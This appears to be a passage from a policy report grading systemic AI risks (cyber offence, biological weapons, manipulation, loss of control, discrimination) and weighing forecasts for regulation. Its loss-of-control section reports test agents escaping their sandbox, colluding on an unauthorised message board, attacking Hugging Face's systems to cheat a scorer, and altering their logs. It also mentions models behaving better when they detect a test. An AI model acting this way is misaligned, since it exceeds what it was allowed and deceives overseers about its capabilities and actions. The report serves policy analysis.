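Capability tests are cheaper because the model answers questions or carries out tasks by itself, without volunteers. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. It distinguishes general capability tests from safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. One survey found 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow topic, and many use model-written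 questions, which can be unreliable. Fixed questions also miss dangers that nobody anticipated.

Such tests can overstate or understate the danger. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do, so the result overstates what an ordinary user could get from the released product. It may roughly match what someone could get by stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards. A test can understate the danger if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, a problem that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls evaluation awareness.

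Persuasion trials have a different weakness. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot and then state their opinions on a scale. Outside a trial, a campaign must get people to start the conversation and keep it going. And people whose opinions shift a few points on a scale may still vote as they always have.

### Cyber offence

In this pathway, an attacker uses a capable model to break into a company or public service, then steals from it or disrupts it. The decisive step is the model doing work that would otherwise have required skilled hackers.

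That step has already occurred in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. A year later Google's threat researchers described what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, which they attributed to Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' tools were fast but left conspicuous traces. Two of the four successful attacks in Switzerland hit operators of critical infrastructure. Microsoft linked an AI tool to an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker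 News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

"Fully automated" has no agreed meaning. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have some interest in making such attacks sound impressive, because all three sell AI, and Google and Microsoft sell security services too. But the Swiss and Indian authorities sell neither, and their reports support the same conclusion.

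Statistics on software flaws look less alarming, because the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% during 2026. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's view that researchers had found most of them with the help of AI.

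That share has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year (Garrity, 2026). The number of exploited flaws rose by 10% compared with the previous six months, but the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025.

Garrity also followed 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%, so there is no sign that AI-found flaws are more dangerous than others, though a modest difference is possible. Patching is a bigger worry. Garrity reports that developers had released patches by 21 July for only 27 of the 1,611 AI-found flaws that VulnCheck tracked against a 90-day disclosure deadline.

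These numbers will probably rise, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. In a second count, Google's researchers found 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). VulnCheck counted 495 in only six months, so the two organisations clearly count different things, and a regulator should not mix their figures.

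Google's researchers also describe how quickly attackers can exploit a published flaw. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Within four days of its disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and by the end of the week five more groups were too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

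The exploited share is weak evidence about AI-run attacks, however, because it measures how many flaws attackers use, not whether they use AI. A criminal whose AI agent exploits an old flaw at a thousand companies in one night adds nothing to the percentage. The 1.4% is decent evidence against the claim that each newly found flaw quickly becomes a new attack, but not against the broader claim that AI has made attackers more dangerous.

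AI-assisted intrusion is therefore an observed harm. A long interruption of electricity, hospital care or payments is a demonstrated hazard, because attackers have got into critical infrastructure but, in these reports, have not shut it down. There is also good reason to consider cyber offence specific to the most advanced models. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step operations.

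### Biological and chemical weapons

Capability tests provide some of the evidence on biological weapons risk. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The test covers knowledge that is hard to look up, which makes it more relevant than a textbook exam, but it does not show what a beginner could do with the answers.

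In 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of people to spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, people with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Both models ran without their usual safeguards. The difference between the two models is the kind of evidence needed to show that a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, as the legal definition requires. But each group had only about ten members, and writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that they were necessary.

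Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the decisive step more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. About half could use AI models, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

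Those percentages amount to four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed an important effect. A trial of this size would detect even a doubling of the success rate less than a third of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Sceptics can fairly say that a direct test found no clear uplift, though people who are more worried can reply that the range includes more than a doubling and that the models in the trial are well over a year old.

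The incident record provides little evidence about AI's role in biological or chemical attacks. Police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet. The attack did not involve a biological or chemical weapon, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to it.

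A biological attack that depends on AI help is still a forecast risk, though a well-supported one. Models can provide the relevant knowledge and improve a plan, but nobody has shown that they get beginners through the laboratory work. Chemical weapons belong in the same grade, but the evidence is thinner because most published trials concern biology. One large trial with a current model might be enough to change the grade for biology.

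### Manipulation

The fear is that someone could use AI to deceive or pressure very many people into changing their beliefs or choices, and so damage an election or public health. The decisive step is a model changing people's minds in conversation, and researchers have measured this in unusually large trials.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with factual claims. Where these techniques made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate. At least a third of the change in opinion remained a month later.

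In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether AI models could persuade voters in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that argued for one of the two candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, at around 10 points for opposition voters.

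These effects are real, and the first is several times larger than studies of American political advertising usually find. But the participants knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to do so. The conversations also included no opposing campaign, whereas in an election both sides could use the same models. The trials measured persuasion, which is often legitimate, while the Code of Practice addresses harmful manipulation. The loss of accuracy is the clearest link between the two.

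In a field experiment, researchers connected with the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for several months and posted more than 1,700 comments without telling the users. They reported in a draft that the accounts changed users' minds several times as often as human commenters did. After protests from the forum, they decided not to publish the study, so other researchers have not been able to check this result properly. The experiment does show that AI accounts can take part in a public debate for months without anyone noticing.

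Large-scale manipulation is a demonstrated hazard, but changing opinions in a trial is far from swaying an electorate. Vanschoren describes tests for harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. The risk also fits the AI Act's definition imperfectly, because the definition is tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training for persuasion could make a small open model about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. If that holds for newer models, the danger depends more on who trains a model, and for what purpose, than on whether it is among the most advanced.

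### Loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The term covers very different events, and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts them by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Apollo Research drew these categories from 12 scenarios it found in 130 publications.

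The most important incident so far took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to see the most they could do. The models got out of their isolated test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to obtain the answers to the test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. They also used accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face had objected in 2024 to listing loss of control as a systemic risk. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called the incident the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's production systems.

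METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's own analysis, which The Decoder cites, counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. This period is shorter than the week METR and Redwood studied because the attack grew out of the wider cheating.

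The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some also tried to alter the records of their actions, but the investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This conclusion relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

The incident showed that a model can leave an environment built to contain it and attack an outside company that nobody told it to attack. OpenAI concluded that capabilities it had called theoretical do apply in real-world settings. The incident also showed that large numbers of agents can organise themselves around a goal their developer does not want, and that the developer may take a week to notice. People can no longer dismiss loss of control on the grounds that no AI system has ever done such things.

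OpenAI has described separate incidents at two outside testing firms, where its models also went beyond the limits of a test and reached the public internet. In September 2026, The Record reported that Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. Leaving a test environment now looks like a recurring failure, at least when developers reduce the safeguards and ask for cyberattacks.

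In the larger scenario, an AI system would also have to keep operating after people tried to stop it, gain enough resources to do great damage, and then do that damage. In July people were still able to step in. Hugging Face's AI-based anomaly detection picked up the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and its security team stopped it. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. Under Apollo Research's definitions, the intrusion was probably a deviation.

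Suppose that three more steps separate an escape like the July intrusion from a catastrophe. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, one escape in eight ends in catastrophe, compared with one in a thousand if each has a 10% chance. The intrusion shows that such an escape is possible but provides little evidence for choosing between these probabilities, so people who agree on every fact about it can still disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

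But it should raise concern about one of the later steps. Stopping a system depends on noticing what it is doing, and OpenAI noticed late. Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's own account, agents began using such message boards during training in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. METR and Redwood did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would be enough. OpenAI has published a report on the incident, but the investigators did not check its claims.

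Bounded loss of control is a demonstrated hazard because its decisive step has happened. An AI system has acted against its operators' wishes on live systems. Strict loss of control is still a forecast risk.

### Discrimination

The main difficulty with discrimination is tracing a harm to a model. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the platform X, including praise for Hitler. Its developer, xAI, apologised and traced the posts to a change in the chatbot's instructions that was active for about 16 hours. Because the posts were public and the company admitted the cause, the incident is clearly an observed harm.

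Unfair decisions about jobs, credit or care are harder to observe. A person turned down by a biased system usually cannot compare their result with those of other applicants. Researchers therefore create the comparison themselves. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the case notes of 617 people in social care in England, made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and had models summarise both versions. Across 29,616 pairs of summaries, Google's Gemma described men's health problems in more serious terms than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Care workers who relied on Gemma's summaries might give women less help, but the study did not follow any real decisions.

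In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates using recommendations deliberately biased by race. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations in about 90% of cases. Human review, the usual safeguard against biased software, may therefore provide little protection. But the bias in this experiment was artificial, and much of it was stronger than anyone would expect from a real model.

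Discriminatory content is thus an observed harm, while large-scale discriminatory decisions are a demonstrated hazard. None of this evidence suggests that the danger grows with a model's capability. Gemma and Llama 3 gave different results despite being of the same generation, and xAI blamed its instructions to the model rather than the model's abilities. Discrimination has some of the firmest evidence of actual harm among the five risks, but the case for calling it "specific" to the most advanced models is probably the weakest.

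### Grades and what would change them

The table gives each risk's grade in December 2026. Where the smaller and larger versions of a harm have different grades, it gives both.

| Risk | Grade | Finding that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Observed harm for intrusions and theft; demonstrated hazard for long interruptions of essential services | An AI-run attack that shuts down a power grid, hospital network or payment system would make the larger harm observed |
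| Biological and chemical weapons | Forecast risk | A large trial in which beginners with a current model complete the laboratory work clearly more often than those without it would make this a demonstrated hazard |
| Manipulation | Demonstrated hazard | Proof that a covert AI campaign changed how people voted would make it an observed harm; repeated field trials with no effect would make it a forecast risk |
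| Loss of control | Demonstrated hazard for bounded loss of control; forecast risk for strict loss of control | An AI system that causes great damage while its operators try and fail to stop it would make the bounded form an observed harm |
| Discrimination | Observed harm for discriminatory content; demonstrated hazard for large-scale unfair decisions | An audit of real hiring or care decisions that traces unequal treatment to a general-purpose model would make the larger harm observed |

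## Deciding how much weight a forecast can bear

Biological weapons and strict loss of control are forecast risks, so any duty to address them depends on a prediction. Regulators can now check how accurate past forecasts about AI have been. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast models improve. Their predictions about what people would do with the models have been too high in some cases and too low in others, once by a factor of five.

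### How forecasters arrive at a number

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. It also tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, which the research organisation METR measures by how long the tasks would take a human expert. That length has doubled about every seven months for six years.

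Extending either line assumes that money, chips, data and electricity will keep arriving at the same pace. It also assumes that the measure keeps its meaning, although test tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as incomplete information. Small errors in the slope quickly become large errors in the forecast. Bengio and colleagues put the yearly gain from better algorithms at about threefold, but the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, a twofold gain compounds to a factor of 16 and a sixfold gain to almost 1,300. Some abilities also appear suddenly, so a smooth average can hide when a model first becomes able to do something dangerous.

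A survey of experts assumes that people who know a field can turn what they know into probabilities. Its results also depend on how the questions are worded. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One early question asked panellists how many of their fellow panellists would later describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of each kind of progress, which the question had not asked for. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

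A forecasting tournament adds scores and prizes. In 2022 the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The method assumes that skill on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. Nobody can score a prediction about human extinction by 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, hoping that careful people would converge on the truth.

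A risk model splits a scenario into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplies them. It assumes that the list of steps is right and that no other route leads to the same harm. Uncertainty about the steps can also make the average misleading. In an invented scenario with two steps, each step's probability is equally likely to be 2% or 50%, independently of the other's. The average for each step is 26%, so the average risk is 26% of 26%, or 6.8%. But the true risk is 25% in one case out of four, 1% in two, and 0.04% in one.

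Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applies this reasoning to AI that escapes human control and gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the probability of a catastrophe. A regulator that must decide today should still use the average, because the one bad case accounts for nearly all the expected harm. But the regulator would gain a lot from finding out which case applies.

Bengio and colleagues describe four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches people at cognitive work. The OECD considers all four plausible and does not assign them probabilities. Because the scenarios cover almost every outcome, nobody can score them for accuracy, but a provider can use them to check whether its safety plans would hold up in each.

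### What forecasters got right and wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with the outcomes for the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does the same for a survey of 421 people, most of whom were fairly new to AI work and expected fast progress. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of the trial in which beginners attempted the laboratory work of producing a virus.

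| Study | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 |
| 2022 tournament | Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters), 0.60 million (experts) | 0.01 million tonnes |
| 2025 survey | Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
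| 2025 survey | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| 2025 survey | Best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| 2025 survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 2025 survey | Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Laboratory trial | Beginners with AI who complete the core tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
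| Laboratory trial | Beginners with only the internet who complete them | 12% | 6.6% |

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated it in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These four surprises are not independent, since a single underestimate of how fast models would improve could produce all of them.

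Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, but no more accurate than the trend rule. This is partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen. Even so, a regulator that wants to know what models will be able to do next year may learn as much from extending the current trend as from a panel of forecasters.

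In 2026, AI models improved faster than even an extrapolation of past trends predicted. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time at about half an hour. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach three hours in about a year and a half. By April the baseline was an hour and a half, and LEAP's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, METR put the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The February figure was some months old when it was published, but that explains only part of the gap between the extrapolation and METR's result.

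Panellists have revised their views less than one might expect after such surprises. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts who answered both times raised their expectation of AI's impact on society by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Why accuracy about capabilities does not carry over to harm

The evidence from biology does not show that forecasters who underestimate AI's capabilities also underestimate its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study that asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.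 Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in 2025.

So these experts expected a capability to arrive years later than it did. But when Parry and colleagues asked how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory, the median forecast was far too high. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate. Their median forecast for the group that used AI was 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The samples were small, and the difference between virologists and superforecasters could be partly due to chance.

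Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did, they gave a median of 0.7%. That increase is proportionally smaller than the fivefold difference in laboratory success, so they seem to think that other things also limit the danger, perhaps including how few people want to start an epidemic.

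The two studies' estimates are hard to reconcile. A model had already matched the virologists by the time of the second study, so if forecasters had held to the first study's conditional forecast of 1.5%, their later estimates should have been near it. The median in the second study began at 0.3%. The participants and the exact definition of the outbreak differed, so the gap does not prove inconsistency, but it is a reason not to write a conditional forecast into a rule on the assumption that forecasters would stand by it.

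Harm depends on more than a model's ability. Someone has to want to cause it, get past the safeguards and obtain materials, while defenders also improve. Forecasters also get less practice at predicting harm than at predicting test scores, because new scores appear every month and catastrophes are rare. And a good warning can turn out to be wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm.

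In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Epoch AI similarly found in the 2025 survey that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as those who expected it later. A regulator therefore cannot use forecasters' accuracy on last year's scores to decide whose view of a catastrophe is right.

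### Whether extinction probabilities belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should disregard all estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Two of the three ways they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic are to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, and to rely on a tested theory. Astronomers do both when they estimate the risk from asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extend the pattern to large ones. AI offers neither a set of similar events nor such a theory.

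The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, and people's estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the lowest quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument with money at stake.

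Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot settle which forecasters to trust, because scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, while the second never gives a figure below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But such cases are a small share of all forecasts, and each barely affects the score. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

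By contrast, the first of those scoring rules can penalize underestimates heavily, and the penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. Someone unsure between a low and a high figure therefore has a reason to report the high one. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect selection bias, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Finally, they argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a guess expressed as a precise number does not meet that standard.

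This is a strong argument against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but a weaker one for ignoring the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. As a reader of their essay pointed out, that is also a forecast, with no more past cases behind it than the ones they criticise. They answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict others, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But choosing such policies still requires some idea of their drawbacks and of the other harms they prevent.

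The argument also covers only part of what the AI Act regulates. Epidemics and long power cuts are far less unusual than extinction, and both have observable precursors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because forecasters can build a record on them. A later essay in the same line of argument, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concedes that slow adoption by companies offers no protection against misuse, since attackers need not wait for organisations to change. It holds that the danger depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Forecasters can study this balance, and regulators can influence it.

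### Acting before the evidence is complete

A regulator that distrusts a forecast may prefer to wait for firmer evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", and Bengio and colleagues keep the term in the 2026 edition. Models improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and major laws take years. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to preventable harm.

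A government faces less of a dilemma when a measure lets it act and learn at the same time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, such as requirements to register models, assess their risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence.

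Casper and colleagues also doubt that the evidence governments would wait for is neutral. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. A machine can work well until it fails badly, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did after nine successful launches. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation.

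Bias can also lead people to overstate risks. People whose job is to look for dangers have some reason to find them, and AI companies may like their models to sound powerful. Casper and colleagues also make process rules seem less burdensome than the AI Act's are. They treat some unnecessary paperwork as a negligible burden in exchange for a register of models, which is reasonable. But a full set of model evaluations needs scarce specialists, and the Commission can use what it learns to order a model off the market. Casper and colleagues respond to the worry that process rules lead to stricter ones by saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. A company might still object that officials can misread information.

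The EU had already taken most of their advice. By their count in February 2025, it fully met nine of 15 goals for gathering evidence and partly met five. The one it did not meet was giving courts the power to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors.

Casper and colleagues direct part of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argues that the evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard. It also asks for research on how much AI adds to existing risk, and for a plan that matches policies to different conditions. Casper and colleagues find these milestones too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met, and object that five of the co-authors did not disclose ties to companies. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the article's argument,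 but they do not refute it. The article demands strong evidence only for commitments that are hard to undo, which is close to what Casper and colleagues say about substantive rules.

The two camps have since moved closer. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with Bommasani as first-named author, counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. It notes that people can predict the great damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The same year, Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* that policy should both follow evidence and speed up its production.

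The nuclear example is easier than most AI cases, because physicists had a theory of the bomb before they built one. But the broader definition of evidence is right, and the remaining dispute is narrower: how much evidence a regulator needs for each kind of duty. A well-argued forecast seems enough to justify requiring a provider to test for a danger and report the results. An order to withdraw a model is much more burdensome and harder to reverse, so it should normally require a demonstrated hazard as well.

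### When a duty pays for itself

A calculation with invented figures helps show how much depends on the forecast. Suppose a set of duties costs €50 million a year and guards against an event that would cause €50 billion in losses. The duties cut the yearly probability of that event by 20%, for example from 1% to 0.8%.

If *p* is the yearly probability without the duties, the duties avoid an expected loss of 0.2 × *p* × €50 billion, or €10 billion × *p*. They break even at *p* = 0.5%, where this equals €50 million.

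| Yearly probability without the duties | Expected loss avoided per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €10 million | €50 million | −€40 million |
| 0.5% | €50 million | €50 million | 0 |
| 1% | €100 million | €50 million | +€50 million |

Real experts' forecasts vary much more than the figures in this table. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts put the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%. At the lower probability, the duties would avoid an expected loss of €0.5 million a year, a hundredth of their cost, while at the higher one they would avoid an expected loss of twice their cost.

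Averaging does not remove the problem, because the result depends on the type of average. Suppose a regulator trusts two experts equally, and one forecasts 0.1% and the other 1%. The duties just pass if the regulator uses the ordinary average, 0.55%, but fail if it uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two forecasts multiplied together), which is 0.32%. Statisticians can defend either method, so the regulator should publish the range and its reasons for weighting the experts as it did.

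The other inputs are also forecasts. If the duties cut the risk by only 10%, the break-even probability doubles to 1%. If instead the loss is €1 trillion, which is more realistic for a severe epidemic, the break-even probability falls to 0.025%. At €50 trillion it is 0.0005%, and almost any fear would justify the duties. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. A regulator can guard against it by requiring a pathway to the loss, however large the loss would be.

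When experts disagree this widely, lowering the cost of a duty is often more useful than arguing about the probability. A measure that achieved the same 20% for €10 million would break even at a probability of 0.1%, which many sceptics could accept. A duty that also produces evidence is worth more than the table shows, because that evidence will inform the next decision.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. Before adopting an expensive duty, a regulator could similarly ask both sides which test result would change their minds.

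### What preparation time is worth

A forecast can be valuable even when its date is wrong, because safeguards take time to build. In an extension of the invented example, the yearly probability is 0.1% now but will jump to 1% once models gain a certain ability, and the duties take two years to set up. If the regulator starts only when the ability appears, it loses two years of net benefit at €50 million a year, or €100 million in total.

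If duties based on a forecast begin too soon, each early year has a net cost of €40 million. Waiting would therefore have been cheaper only if the duties began more than two and a half years early. That margin matters because forecasters have often predicted that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did.

But the calculation assumes that the ability will arrive. If it never does, society loses €40 million a year until somebody ends the duties. Preparing first, by designing a test and training people to run it, costs much less than imposing the full duties at once, and the work keeps most of its value if the ability arrives a year later than expected.

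### The forecasts that the Code requires

The Code of Practice asks signatories for two kinds of forecast. One is in Measure 1.1 of its safety chapter, which covers the provider's framework for managing systemic risks. The provider divides each risk into tiers and must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other providers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

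Measure 3.1 requires Signatories to gather information about each systemic risk from sources other than tests of a particular model, in as much depth as the risk deserves. The methods it lists include expert panels and forecasts of general trends, such as those in algorithmic efficiency, computation, data and energy. Signatories can choose among the methods, so the measure encourages trend forecasting without strictly requiring it for every risk.

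Both measures mostly call for the kind of forecast that has a decent track record. A company knows its own training plans, and it is usually easier to establish whether a model has reached a tier than whether a catastrophe is near. Neither measure requires a company to predict the date of an attack. Elsewhere, the Code calls for signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can give these estimates in words or numbers.

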